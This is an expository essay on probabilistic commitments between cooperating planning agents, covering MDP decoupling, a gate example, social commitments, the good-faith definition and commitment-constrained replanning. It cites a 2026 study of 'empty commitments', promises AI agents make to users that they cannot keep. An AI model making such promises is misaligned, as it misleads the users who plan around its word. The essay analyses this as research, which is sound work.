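# Commitments between cooperating agents: what to promise, how to model a promise, and when to trust it

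## Why agents that depend on each other make commitments

In the study of multi-agent systems, a commitment is a promise that one agent makes to another about the effects of its own future actions. An agent is anything that chooses actions to further some goal, such as a delivery drone, a household robot, a piece of software, or a person. Computer scientists have worked on commitments since at least the early 1990s because an agent that shares its surroundings with others often cannot plan well until it knows something about what they will do. A commitment provides part of that knowledge.

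*Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2023) uses turn signals to introduce the idea. To avoid a collision at an intersection, drivers need to know which road an approaching car will take out of it, and a blinking light is enough to tell them. The car's driver could also tell them how much fuel the car holds, its destination, when it is due there, and how impatient the driver feels, but almost none of this would help them avoid a collision.

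The agent that makes a commitment is the provider, and the agent that plans around it is the recipient. In the simplest case, there is one of each, and the recipient needs something that only the provider can bring about, while the provider can pursue its own goals without the recipient.

### Two planning problems and one gate

Each agent plans separately, and the usual model of its planning is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the agent could be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state after each action, the rewards it collects, and a horizon, which is the number of steps after which the process ends. A policy assigns an action to every state, possibly with some randomness. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it from the first step to the horizon. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible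 value.

Zhang and colleagues use a small example. Ten locations lie in a row, numbered 0 to 9, and the recipient starts at location 3. At each step it can move left, move right or stay put. It receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches either end of the row. A gate stands between locations 0 and 1, and only the provider can open or close it. The horizon is ten steps. The provider has a separate MDP, with its own states and rewards, and operating the gate may keep it from actions that would earn it more reward.

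The recipient's state therefore has two parts. One part, l, contains whatever the recipient can change by its own actions, which here is its location. The other part, u, is the commitment feature: the condition that the recipient cares about and only the provider can change, here whether the gate is open. The probability of moving from one state to the next, when the recipient takes action a, splits into two factors:

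P(l′, u′ | l, u, a) = Pu(u′ | u) × Pl(l′ | l, u, a)

The action a appears only in the second factor. The recipient cannot move the gate, but whether its step left from location 1 succeeds depends on the gate. The first factor, Pu, is the provider's influence on the recipient. It depends entirely on the provider's policy and determines how likely the gate is to be open at each time step.

This way of splitting the problem goes back to *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2010), which calls models of this kind transition-decoupled. Its version covers teams of any size whose agents only partly observe their own surroundings. In one example, a satellite can plan a path for a rover on a distant planet. Planning the path takes the satellite two hours and fails one time in five, for instance because the images are too blurry. Without a path, the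 rover needs six hours to reach its site; with one, it needs three hours, with probability 0.9. The satellite also forecasts weather and photographs other regions, but those tasks matter to the rover only if they change the chance that a path will exist. Once the rover knows that chance for each hour, it can solve its remaining planning problem alone. The model allows one agent to change the conditions under which another acts next, but it does not allow two agents acting at the same moment to jointly determine the result of a single step.

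In the gate example, the recipient can go right or left. Walking right to location 9 takes six steps and is worth −6 whatever the provider does. Walking left takes three steps and is worth −3 if the gate is open when the recipient gets there. If the gate is still closed, the recipient can wait beside it at location 1, but loses 1 for each step it waits. Adding up the walking and waiting steps gives the best choice for each opening time.

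| Gate opens at time | Value of going left and waiting | Value of going right | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or earlier | −3 | −6 | left |
| 3 | −4 | −6 | left |
| 4 | −5 | −6 | left |
| 5 | −6 | −6 | no difference |
| 6 | −7 | −6 | right |
| never | −10 | −6 | right |

The likelihood that the gate will open matters as well as the timing. Suppose that the gate will open at time 2 with probability q and otherwise stay shut for good. If the recipient goes left and finds the gate shut, it is at location 1, eight steps from the far end, so the trip costs it 10 in total. Going left is then worth −3q − 10(1 − q), which exceeds the −6 for going right only when q is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The recipient faces the reverse problem when the gate starts open, because the provider might shut it. If the provider does so just before the recipient's third step, the recipient is again at location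 1 and the trip again costs 10, so it would have done better to go right from the start.

The recipient can see whether the gate is currently open, but its right first step depends on when the provider will move the gate, which the recipient cannot see.

### A central planner, whole plans, or a short promise

One remedy is to have a single planner solve both planning problems and control both agents. Zhang and colleagues grant that this can give the most efficient coordination, and it would be easy for one gate and ten locations. They object that in larger systems the agents are often far apart, with limited sensing and communication, and that a central planner is both a computational bottleneck and a point of vulnerability.

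Finding the best joint policy is computationally very hard. In the general model of a team whose members each see only part of the world, the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations and, as Witwicki and Durfee note, doubly exponentially with the number of agents and the horizon. For example, an agent with two actions and two possible observations per step can have 31 distinct histories over five steps, and so has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. A pair of such agents has over four billion billion joint policies. Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, in *Coordinating Highly Contingent Plans*, also start from the difficulty of optimal coordination under uncertainty, and propose that commitments between the agents drive their policies instead.

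A second remedy keeps the planning separate and has the provider send its whole policy to the recipient. But a policy only specifies what the provider will do in each of its states. To predict when the gate is likely to be open, the recipient also needs the provider's transition probabilities and must work through the provider's problem as well as its own. The message is also long. In the random test problems that Zhang and colleagues use, the provider can be in any of 10 states at each of 20 steps, so a complete policy is a table of up to 200 entries.

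Most of those entries would make no difference to the recipient. Witwicki and Durfee show this with two rovers, one of which must prepare a site before the other can benefit from a visit. The first rover can prepare the site only between times 3 and 4. It also has other sites to visit and many policies for visiting them, but the second rover needs to know only the probability that the site is ready at time 4. Two policies that differ only in what the first rover does after time 3 give the same probability, so the second rover has no reason to distinguish them. If the first rover may prepare the site at any time, the second rover needs a probability for each time step. Even then, the size of the description depends on how many features the agents share, not on how complex the rest of the provider's problem is.

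Witwicki and Durfee tested whether agents could plan by searching over influences instead of policies. On random two-agent problems, their method became much faster as they narrowed the window in which one agent could affect the other, while the run times of two methods that search over policies changed little. On ten problems with four agents in a chain, exact search took 3,832 seconds on average and improved the team's reward by 22.7% over agents that did not coordinate. When they treated probabilities within 0.1 of each other as the same, the time fell to 209 seconds and the team kept 99% of the reward. These were small problems (six time steps, three tasks per agent), and Witwicki and Durfee call the results initial. They also expect the advantage to shrink when agents are tightly coupled. That seems right, because if nearly everything one agent does matters to the other, a summary of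 what matters is about as long as the plan.

A probabilistic commitment goes further than sharing the influence. It specifies one time T and one probability p, and the provider promises to act so that the gate will be open at time T with probability at least p. For a gate that moves at most once, the full influence over 20 steps is a list of 20 probabilities, and the commitment sets a minimum for one of them.

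Commitments clearly reduce communication. They also reduce computation, because they let the two agents plan separately. The provider solves its own MDP with the added constraint that its policy must deliver the promise. The recipient puts the promise into its own model, fills in the remaining time steps with a guess, and solves that model. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues point out in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* that the recipient can then value its own plans without learning anything more about the provider's policy. Neither agent has to model the other's states, actions or rewards. The agents still have to find a good pair (T, p), which can take a lot of computation because both must solve a planning problem for each candidate.

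The short form also lets the provider change its plans as long as it keeps the promise. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 article illustrates this with a rover that uses a noisy sensor to explore a grid of rocks, some valuable and some worthless. The rover promises to leave the area by a certain time with a certain probability. It does not yet know which rocks are worth a visit, and working out a complete policy for every possible run of sensor readings is intractable in all but the simplest cases. So it replans as it gets new readings, and each new plan must still respect the promise. When the two agents reach their agreement, the provider may not know what policy it will end up following, so it could not send that policy even over a perfect channel. This is a stronger argument against sending whole plans than the length of the message.

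That freedom makes planning harder for the recipient. A promise that the gate will be open by time 6 allows it to open at time 2 or at time 6, and the table above gives opposite directions for those two cases.

Two agents that coordinate through so little information can still do almost as well as a central planner that sees everything. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) tested this in a kitchen adapted from the video game Overcooked. A chef chops a tomato and puts it on a plate, and a waiter delivers it. The chef must also watch a pot that may start to boil, and the waiter has a customer to look after. Each sees only its own half of the kitchen. The chef commits to having the tomato on the plate by some time with some probability. To set these terms, the chef offers a few options and the waiter picks one. Their combined reward was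 scored on a scale where the central planner gets 100 and a pair that makes no commitment and never delivers the food gets 0. Over 50 problems, the commitments averaged 99.6 when the chef offered two options and 99.8 when it offered five. A commitment chosen at random scored 14.5.

This result is about as good as one could hope for, but it comes from a single small kitchen with one dependence, a setting that suits the method. The figure for random commitments seems at least as informative. A random promise recovers little of what a central planner would achieve, so nearly all of the benefit comes from making a good one.

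### Whose reward counts

Zhang and colleagues call two agents cooperative when they aim to maximise the sum of their expected rewards, the joint value. A commitment is good for such a pair if it raises the joint value, so the provider should accept a loss whenever the recipient gains more than the provider gives up. Opening the gate by time 2 instead of leaving it shut raises the recipient's value from −6 to −3. If opening it lowers the provider's value by 2, the joint value rises by 1 and the provider should promise to do it. If it lowers the provider's value by 4, a cooperative pair leaves the gate shut and the recipient walks right. This rule assumes that a unit of reward means the same to both agents, which is reasonable for two robots with one owner but less obvious for two firms.

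Agents with no interest in each other's reward also make commitments. A bookseller promises delivery because the buyer pays, and a provider may open a gate in return for a side payment. The reason for the promise doesn't change the recipient's planning problem, which is to decide which way to walk once the two have agreed.

Any such pair faces three questions. The first is what to promise, since an earlier time or a higher probability helps the recipient but restricts the provider. The second is how the recipient should model the promise, since it covers one moment and the recipient has to plan for all of them. The third is when to trust it. *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments* (2016) starts from the fact that even an agent that pursues its promise faithfully cannot guarantee the outcome, so a gate that stays shut does not prove bad faith. The provider may also have made a promise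 it cannot deliver at all. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that AI agents make to their users, defines a rate for such promises. A recipient at location 3 has to take its first step before it can find out which kind of promise it has.

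## What a commitment promises when outcomes are uncertain

A provider may promise that a gate will be open, or only that it will do its part towards opening it. If the gate stays shut, the provider has broken the first promise but not necessarily the second. A provider whose actions always succeed can treat the two as the same promise, but few providers are that reliable. Researchers have used the word "commitment" for both, as well as for an agent's private intentions and its forecasts of its own behaviour.

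### Four things called a commitment

In early work on artificial intelligence, a commitment involved only one agent. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), describe how firmly an agent holds a goal by when it may drop that goal. The firmest case, as Rao and Georgeff summarise it in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), is an agent that keeps its goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never will. If a robot with such an intention to open the gate changes its mind, it has been inconsistent, but it hasn't let anyone down, because it owed nothing to anyone.

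A social commitment is something one agent owes another. Munindar Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems* (2012), reviews about twenty years of work on the idea, much of it in debate with Cristiano Castelfranchi, who drew on social psychology. Singh calls the provider the debtor and the recipient the creditor. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. If a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, the shipper owes the delivery to the merchant.

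Social commitments are usually conditional. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) gives the example of a seller, Bookie, who commits to Alice to deliver a book if she pays $12. The commitment's state depends on whether the payment (the condition) and the delivery (the promised result) have happened.

| Alice pays | Bookie delivers | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet | Not yet | Conditional: Bookie does not yet owe the book |
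| Yes | Not yet | Detached: Bookie now owes the book |
| Yes or no | Yes | Discharged |
| Yes | Never | Violated |

Payment and delivery can happen in either order, so Bookie may deliver before Alice pays. The commitment binds only Bookie. If Alice has a duty to pay, it comes from a separate commitment in which she is the debtor.

The debtor creates a commitment and can cancel it or delegate it to a new debtor. The creditor can release the debtor or assign the commitment to a new creditor. Castelfranchi holds that no commitment exists until the creditor accepts it, partly because an agent could otherwise "commit" to harming somebody. Munindar Singh thinks the debtor's word is enough. For example, a customer can take up a shop's offer without first announcing that the offer is acceptable. The dispute matters little for the gate, because the recipient wants the gate open.

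Commitments of this kind also have a context, the organisation within which the parties interact. In an eBay sale, the context is eBay, which can penalise a seller who does not ship.

An agent can owe something that it does not intend to do. Munindar Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding all of them. It expects some to stay away, and if too many come, it compensates those it turns down. In an earlier proposal for the meaning of messages between agents, Singh gives a more general reason to keep commitments separate from intentions. When different people have built the agents, there is no uniform way to find out what each one believes or intends.

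Other researchers attached probabilities to commitments. According to Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh's *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, Xuan and Lesser (1999) had an agent report how likely each outcome of its commitment was, including how well and when it would deliver. Other agents could then prepare for the unlikely outcomes as well as the likely ones. A later programme for DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a version that needed less computation, in which agents updated their forecasts as events unfolded, exchanged them, and planned again.

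Durfee and Singh object that these probabilities only predict the outcome of whatever plan the agent has chosen. The agent can switch plans and send a new forecast without breaking its commitment. This is a problem for a recipient that has already walked to the gate because of the old forecast, since it can't recover those steps even if the new forecast is more accurate.

Their own proposal keeps the probability, so the recipient knows what to expect, but also makes it binding. A probabilistic commitment in this sense is a constraint that the provider accepts on which policies it may follow.

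### When an agent may drop a commitment

Logical theories of joint goals mostly let agents promise outcomes and then list the acceptable excuses for not achieving them. They usually allow an agent to drop its part of a shared goal if it believes that it cannot do its part, that the goal is no longer worth pursuing, or that another agent has already dropped out. Durfee and Singh (2015) note that the third excuse traces back to one of the other two, since some agent had to drop out first.

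Conventions govern what the agent does next. Under a typical convention, an agent that cannot keep its commitment must tell the agents that depend on it. Jennings (1993) is an early source for these conventions.

Durfee and Singh accept that these rules are reasonable but argue that they give an agent little guidance on how to act while the commitment stands. If an agent may drop its part only when that part has become impossible, it is unclear whether the agent must avoid every action that could make it impossible. If it must, and all of its actions carry some such risk, the rule forbids everything. The rule about goals that are no longer worth pursuing is too permissive, because it could let an agent abandon its partners for something it likes slightly better.

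A duty to inform does not solve this problem. If the provider announces at time 2 that the gate will never open, the recipient is already at location 1, and its trip will cost 10. The same announcement before the first step would have kept the cost to 6. The recipient needs to know at the outset roughly how likely such an announcement is, and a list of permitted excuses does not include that information.

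### The formal statement

Let s₀ be the provider's state when it makes the promise, π the policy it follows from then on, and u* the value of the commitment feature that the recipient wants, here "open". The provider keeps the commitment (T, p) if it follows a policy for which

Pr(u at time T is u* | s₀, π) ≥ p

Durfee and Singh (2015) write the set of policies that satisfy this inequality as Π with the commitment as a subscript. The provider may follow any policy in the set. If the set is empty, the provider cannot make the promise.

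They illustrate the idea with a robot whose switch opens a gate with probability 0.7 on each try. If the robot is standing next to the switch, can try it once per step, and promises something about time 2, it has at most two tries. The gate opens with probability 0 if the robot never tries, 0.7 if it tries only once, and 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 if it tries again after a failure.

This robot therefore cannot keep a promise of 0.95. A promise of 0.9 obliges it to try again if the first try fails. A promise of 0.7 lets it stop after one failure, even if a second try would take almost no effort.

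Durfee and Singh say that the provider must follow a policy that meets the commitment "in expectation", meaning that success must be at least as likely as the provider promised. A provider that promised a probability of 0.1 keeps its word with a policy that succeeds one time in ten, even though failure is more likely than success. The policy does not have to make success as likely as possible, since in that case the robot would always have to make a second try.

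The inequality applies to the probability measured from s₀. If the robot that promised 0.9 fails on its first try, the chance that the gate will be open at time 2 drops to 0.7, which is less than the robot promised. If the inequality had to hold again at every step, the robot would now be in breach without having done anything wrong. But its policy had a probability of 0.91 measured from s₀, so the robot keeps its promise by trying again, even if the second try also fails and the chance of an open gate at time 2 falls to zero.

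A robot can also break its commitment and still deliver the outcome. A second robot makes the same promise of 0.9, but its policy is to try once and then leave. Seven times in ten, the gate opens on that try and the recipient gets what it wanted. By the definition, this robot breaks its commitment every time, because its policy has only a 0.7 probability of success. When the gate opens on the first try, the two robots behave identically, so an observer can't tell which one is acting in good faith.

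Raising p can only shrink the set of permitted policies. The same is true of making T earlier, if the gate stays open once it has opened. The definition does not depend on why the provider made the promise, so it also covers an agent that makes a promise to itself in a later role. A commitment is less restrictive than a jointly optimised plan, which requires each agent to follow a single assigned policy.

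### The argument for good faith

Durfee and Singh's case for this definition has a short chain of reasoning behind it:

1. An agent controls its actions. It does not fully control their outcomes, which also depend on chance.
2. A commitment can bind an agent only in what it controls.
3. So a commitment binds the agent's actions, and in a problem with many steps this means its policy.
4. The policies that count are those that would bring about the promised condition with at least the promised probability.
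5. So an agent that follows such a policy has fulfilled its commitment, whether or not the condition came about.

The first premise is hard to dispute when a switch fails three times in ten. The argument depends mostly on the second, which is less secure. People often bind themselves to outcomes beyond their control. A manufacturer that guarantees a kettle for two years promises a working kettle or a replacement, rather than promising that it was careful. An agent cannot make sure of an uncertain outcome, but it can still agree to bear the loss if the outcome does not come about.

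The argument seems stronger as a claim about planning than as a claim about liability. A planner with an unreliable switch cannot tell when it has done enough to meet a promise to "have the gate open". If it instead promises to follow a policy that opens the gate with probability at least 0.9, it can check each policy against that threshold before acting, and the recipient can plan with that number. The two agents can settle separately who is liable when the gate stays shut.

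### The doctor and the two analyses

Durfee and Singh's main example is a doctor who treats a patient and has a commitment, perhaps an unspoken one, to improve the patient's condition. The treatment may not work, or she may stop it to deal with something more serious. They judge whether she has failed the patient by whether she followed proper standards of care, and don't require a cure.

For the treatment that does not work, the definition gives the answer most people would give. The doctor who stops treatment is a harder case. Suppose that the treatment works for 80% of patients who complete it, and that 5% of patients develop something more serious, for which the doctor abandons the original treatment. Her policy improves the original condition in 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of cases. If she promised a 75% chance of improvement, she keeps her promise to every patient, including those whose treatment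 she abandons, but if she promised 80%, she breaks it with every patient, including those she cures. The definition therefore allows her to change priorities, as long as the probability she promised already took such changes into account.

The analogy with medicine is loose because few doctors state a probability, and their profession sets the standard of care. A software agent that states its own p sets its own standard, which makes the standard more precise but also lets the agent choose an easy one.

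Their second example shows how the stated probability affects the recipient's plans. A software agent can promise a human operator an analysis within 2 minutes with probability at least 0.95, or in 1 minute with probability only 0.5, because its faster tool works in fewer cases. The operator's best plan is to prepare for the result if she gets the first promise, but to start doing the analysis herself, in case the agent fails, if she gets the second. Durfee and Singh assign the second arrangement a lower value for her, although the result might come sooner.

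Suppose the agent made the 1-minute promise, ran the fast tool, and got nothing. It kept its promise, and the operator already has her own analysis under way. Now suppose it promised a 0.95 probability of a result within 2 minutes, but ran only the fast tool and happened to succeed. The operator got her analysis early, but the agent had exposed her to a one-in-two chance of having no result and no backup. When she plans future work with these agents, she should treat the first as reliable and the second as unreliable, but judging them by outcomes would give the opposite ratings.

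### Trustworthiness as stringency

Müller (2006) had taken a similar position in philosophical logic ten years earlier. *A Question of Trust* also judges agents by their strategies. It represents the future as a branching tree, and an agent's choices determine which branches remain open. A strategy specifies how the agent will choose along the way. Both commitments and strategies vary in stringency. An agent lives up to a commitment if its strategy is at least as stringent as the commitment requires, and Müller then considers it trustworthy with respect to that commitment. Its overall trustworthiness is an average over many such cases. In *Living up to one's commitments* (2008), he argues that living up to a commitment matters more for trust than fulfilling it.

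For the switch, "keep trying until the gate opens" is more stringent than "try twice", which is more stringent than "try once". Agents can rank these commitments without knowing that the switch works 70% of the time, which is an advantage over the probabilistic definition when they have no reliable numbers. But a recipient choosing which way to walk needs to know whether the chance of an open gate is above 4/7, and it can't work that out from "fairly stringent".

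Durfee and Singh speculate about how their definition could apply to agents that work from a library of ready-made plans and do not calculate probabilities. Such an agent could commit to carrying out one plan from a particular set. The promise would be only as strong as the least reliable plan in the set, so the agent would need some way to rank its plans by reliability. Müller's ordering looks like a candidate, although nobody appears to have combined it with Durfee and Singh's definition.

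His averaging step is easier to question. An agent could live up to nineteen easy commitments and neglect one that somebody's safety depended on, and a simple average would still make it look very trustworthy.

### Objections

**The recipient needed the outcome.** Munindar Singh gives the example of a trustworthy friend who promises him a ride to the airport but does not turn up, because he forgot or had an emergency. Singh says the friend violated his commitment, perhaps with a good excuse, and that anyone should be able to see this from the fact that no car came. If the answer depended on the friend's beliefs and goals, nobody else could tell whether he had violated the commitment.

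Under the good-faith definition, a friend who had set out to come, and whose plan was reliable enough, kept his promise even if an emergency stopped him. But a friend who forgot because he took no trouble to remember may well not have kept his, since a careless policy is less likely to deliver the ride. The traveller standing outside his house cannot tell which happened, and this is Singh's point.

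Under Durfee and Singh's definition, the friend could have promised a ride with probability 0.9. That promise would have allowed for one missed ride in ten, and the traveller would have known to keep a taxi number at hand. But few people state their promises this way, and a traveller who was simply told "I'll be there" has good reason to side with Munindar Singh.

The same essay by Munindar Singh describes a paramedic nurse who gives a collapsed patient the recommended dose of the recommended drug, but the patient dies. The nurse has not violated his commitment, because he promised his organisation that he would follow its procedure. He promised a course of action, whereas the friend promised a result. A probabilistic commitment resembles the nurse's, except that the provider may choose any procedure that is reliable enough.

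Munindar Singh also separates violation from blame. The marketplace need not penalize a merchant who cancels an order and refunds the customer because a tsunami destroyed the factory, but it probably should penalize one who cancels because he can now get a higher price. So in practice, his approach and the good-faith definition often have the same consequences for the unlucky provider. They differ on whether to record the event as a broken promise, which matters when later customers can see only the record. Durfee and Singh raise, but do not solve, the problem of how outsiders could check good faith without seeing the decisions.

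A verdict of "kept" or "broken" also leaves out how much the recipient received. *Promises Kept, Promises Broken* (2008) gives credit for partial delivery, late delivery, and delivery of something similar to what the provider promised. In its example, a supplier promises a store 10 blue balls by a certain date, among other goods. A store that receives nine blue balls is much better off than one that receives none. The good-faith definition doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, but the two measures are compatible, and a store would reasonably want both.

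A promise with a low p is nearly worthless, and at p = 0 every policy satisfies the definition. For the recipient at location 3, a promise about time 2 can lose all its value well before p falls to 0, because going left is the better choice only if the chance of an open gate is above 4/7. If the provider promises 0.5 and the recipient expects no more than that, the recipient walks right and the promise has no effect.

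The recipient can see when a commitment is weak. A recipient promised a probability of 0.5 knows that it should make other arrangements, as the operator with the 1-minute promise did. A provider that promised 0.9 to get the recipient to walk left, and then followed a policy that achieved only 0.5, would be in breach. The definition cannot make a provider offer a useful probability. Whether it does depends on how the agents choose their commitments.

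**Some conditions make a promise nearly meaningless.** Bookie's condition that Alice must pay is harmless because Alice controls it. Durfee and Singh point out that an agent could also commit to its part of a joint goal on the condition that no better goal of its own comes up in the meantime. Such a promise hardly restricts the agent. Citing Sandholm and Lesser, they add that it is hard to list all the legitimate conditions in advance and to verify them when the agents are far apart. Sandholm and Lesser's remedy is to charge agents a penalty for withdrawing, but the recipient still does not know how likely the provider is to withdraw.

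The probabilistic form accounts for such conditions in p. A provider may follow a policy that abandons the gate when something better appears, but it must count those occasions as failures. If the robot with two tries would leave in one case out of five before touching the switch, its probability of success falls from 0.91 to 0.8 × 0.91, or about 0.73, and it may not promise more than that. The recipient doesn't need to know about the robot's other opportunities, because the lower probability already includes their effect. This is perhaps the best argument for the probabilistic form, though the form requires the provider to know how often something better will turn up.

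**The provider's model may be wrong.** Durfee and Singh assume that the provider accurately models what its actions do, and they set aside promises that it is inherently incapable of keeping, but real providers make such promises. If the switch works only 40% of the time, a robot that tries it twice opens the gate with probability 0.64, well short of the 0.9 it sincerely promised.

Whether that counts as good faith depends on whose probabilities the definition uses. If it uses the robot's own beliefs, the robot acted in good faith, but so would a robot that had never bothered to test its switch. A robot that had tested its switch carefully and been misled would fail a definition based on the true probabilities. The medical example suggests a middle course, since a standard of care covers what a doctor ought to find out as well as how she uses what she knows, but the formal definition says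 nothing about what an agent ought to find out. A robot may also discover the fault after it has promised, when its current policy no longer looks good enough and a policy outside the original set looks better. Durfee and Singh think that a faithful agent might then have to switch policies, but they warn that the commitment would mean nothing without some limit on switching.

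## Changing plans without breaking a commitment

A provider keeps learning after it makes a promise. The robot at the switch may find that the spot is more dangerous than it thought, and a seller who has promised goods to one buyer may get a better offer from another. Good-faith fulfilment lets the provider follow any policy that, at the time of the promise, was likely enough to deliver. But the provider still has to find the best of these policies and know when it may change from one to another.

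### The promise as one extra constraint

A provider that knows its MDP can compute an optimal policy with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each unknown is an occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected number of times the provider takes action a in state s. In these models each state includes the time step, so the provider visits a state at most once, and x(s, a) is the probability that it reaches s and takes a there.

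In 2016, Zhang and colleagues wrote the provider's problem in this form. The provider maximises the sum of x(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward, subject to:

- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action
- Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′, with 1 added on the right if s′ is the starting state
- Σ x(s, a) ≥ p, summing over all actions and over the states at time T in which the commitment feature has the promised value

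The equation makes the chance of being in a state equal the chance of arriving there. The last inequality is the commitment, and without it this would be the standard program for an MDP. The provider turns the solution into a policy by dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in s.

Suppose the robot whose switch works 70% of the time has promised that the gate will be open at time 2 with probability 0.8, and each try carries a penalty of 1. Let x₁ be the probability that it tries the switch on the first step, and x₂ the probability that it finds the gate still shut and tries on the second. The gate opens with probability 0.7x₁ + 0.7x₂, so keeping the promise requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8/7. The robot can meet this exactly by always trying on the first step and, after a failure, trying again with probability 10/21. This takes 1.14 tries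 on average. A robot that could not randomise would have to try again after every failure, which takes 1.3 tries on average. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that once a provider has a commitment to keep, the best deterministic policy can earn strictly less than the best randomised one, which never happens in an ordinary MDP.

### Three ways to plan around news about rewards

The 2016 paper assumes that the provider knows what its actions do but is unsure what rewards they bring. The provider has a list of possible reward functions and a prior probability for each, and it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes rewards. Zhang and colleagues compare three algorithms for this setting.

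Mean Reward averages the possible reward functions, weighted by their prior probabilities. It then solves the linear program once and follows the resulting policy to the end. This takes little computation because the program has only one unknown for each pair of state and action, but the provider gets no benefit from what it learns along the way.

Extended Belief State plans for everything the provider might learn. It replaces each state with a belief state, which combines the physical state with the current probabilities of the reward functions. The algorithm lists every belief state the provider could reach, gives each one its own variables, and solves one large linear program with the same commitment constraint. The resulting policy is optimal and includes a response to anything the provider might learn, so the provider never has a reason to change it. However, the number of belief states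 grows exponentially with the horizon. In RockSample, where a rover explores a grid of good and bad rocks, a 3 × 3 grid with three rocks and six time steps produces about 100 million belief states.

Commitment-Constrained Iterative Mean Reward (CCIMR) re-plans as it goes. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities of the reward functions.
2. It recomputes the average reward from these probabilities.
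3. If the average has changed, it solves the Mean Reward program again. The occupancy measures for earlier time steps must keep their old values, and the whole policy, measured from the starting state, must still satisfy the commitment.
4. It takes the next action and returns to the beginning of the list.

CCIMR therefore solves at most one program of the Mean Reward size per step.

The paper's theorem on the value of the three algorithms puts them in this order:

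Mean Reward ≤ CCIMR ≤ Extended Belief State

The lower bound comes from comparing a version of CCIMR that stops updating after step k with one that updates once more. The two behave identically up to step k, after which the second either keeps the old policy or chooses a better one. Repeating this comparison for each step shows that CCIMR, which updates until the end, does at least as well as Mean Reward, which never updates. The upper bound holds because Extended Belief State finds the best of all policies that keep the commitment, including those that depend on the whole history. This requires CCIMR to keep the commitment too, since an agent that breaks it can earn more reward than the best agent that keeps it.

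The experiments produced values in this order. In one test, a robot had five steps to open a user's gate and could use two switches. The first worked with probability 0.7, but standing there could lower the robot's reward if an enemy approached. The second was always safe and worked with probability 0.5. With Extended Belief State, the joint value of robot and user was highest when the robot promised to open the gate with probability 0.62. With either of the other methods, the best promise was 0.5. Apparently, a provider can promise more if it has prepared for bad news.

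On RockSample, Extended Belief State was too slow to use, and CCIMR earned about two to three times as much as Mean Reward. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks and 49 steps, CCIMR earned 53.58 and took 55 seconds, while Mean Reward earned 28.00 and took 8 seconds. These figures do not include how often the rover left the grid by the times it had promised, which matters for CCIMR in particular.

### A switch that breaks the promise

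Suppose that chance leads the provider to state X or state Y, with probability 1/2 each. Plan 1 delivers only in X and plan 2 only in Y, so the provider can keep a promise to deliver with probability 0.5 by following either plan throughout. But if it starts on plan 1 and switches to plan 2 only when it reaches X, it never delivers, because it follows plan 2 in X and plan 1 in Y.

A safe rule follows from adding up the cases. Let Pr(s) be the probability of being in state s when the provider considers a switch, and let q(s) be the old plan's chance of success from s. The old plan kept the promise, so

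Σ Pr(s) q(s) ≥ p

Now let q′(s) be the chance of success from s after any switch. The switch cannot change Pr(s), which depends only on what has already happened. If q′(s) ≥ q(s) in every state, then

Σ Pr(s) q′(s) ≥ Σ Pr(s) q(s) ≥ p

and the promise still holds. So a switch must not lower the chance of success from the state that the provider has reached. The same argument covers the next switch, with the new plan in the role of the old one. If the provider's decision also depends on news, s has to include the news.

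In the example, plan 1 is certain to succeed from X, so a provider in X may switch only to another plan that is certain to succeed. From Y, plan 1 cannot succeed, so the provider may switch to any plan. If the robot that promised 0.8 fails on its first try, its policy still succeeds with probability 10/21 × 0.7 = 1/3, so any new policy must succeed with at least that probability.

CCIMR applies a weaker test, which a new policy passes if it would have kept the promise had the provider followed it from the start. Plan 2 passes this test even in X. The 2016 proof sketch multiplies the probability that CCIMR ends up with a given policy by that policy's chance of success from the starting state, then adds up the products. This is valid only if the policy that CCIMR ends up with is independent of the states the provider reaches. Information about rewards often does depend on the state, because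 an agent commonly learns the reward at a place by going there.

Suppose delivering in Y costs the provider 2.2, while delivering in X costs either 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average cost in X is 2, which is lower, so the provider starts with plan 1. If it learns the cost in X whether it is in X or Y, it keeps plan 1 when that cost is 1 and switches to plan 2 when it is 3. It makes the same choice in both places, so the chance of delivery stays at 0.5. If it learns the cost only by arriving in X, it abandons delivery there whenever the cost is 3 and never delivers in Y to make up for it.

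| How the provider plans | Where it learns the cost in X | Chance of delivery | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Reward | Either state | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| CCIMR | Either state | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| CCIMR | Only in X | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Extended Belief State | Either state, or only in X | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Plan 1 with the safe rule | Either state, or only in X | 0.5 | 1.00 |

When the provider learns the cost only in X, CCIMR delivers half as often as promised. It also achieves a higher value than Extended Belief State, whose value is therefore not an upper bound on CCIMR's in this case. The 2016 argument supports the promised delivery rate and the upper bound only when news about rewards is independent of the state reached.

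For the update, the table uses Zhang and colleagues' linear program, which sums reward over every state at the current time step or later. Their equation for the same update counts only the reward from the provider's current state. Under the equation, the provider would behave even worse and never deliver. Whether it learned that the cost in X was high or low, it would adopt plan 2, because that plan lets it do nothing in X.

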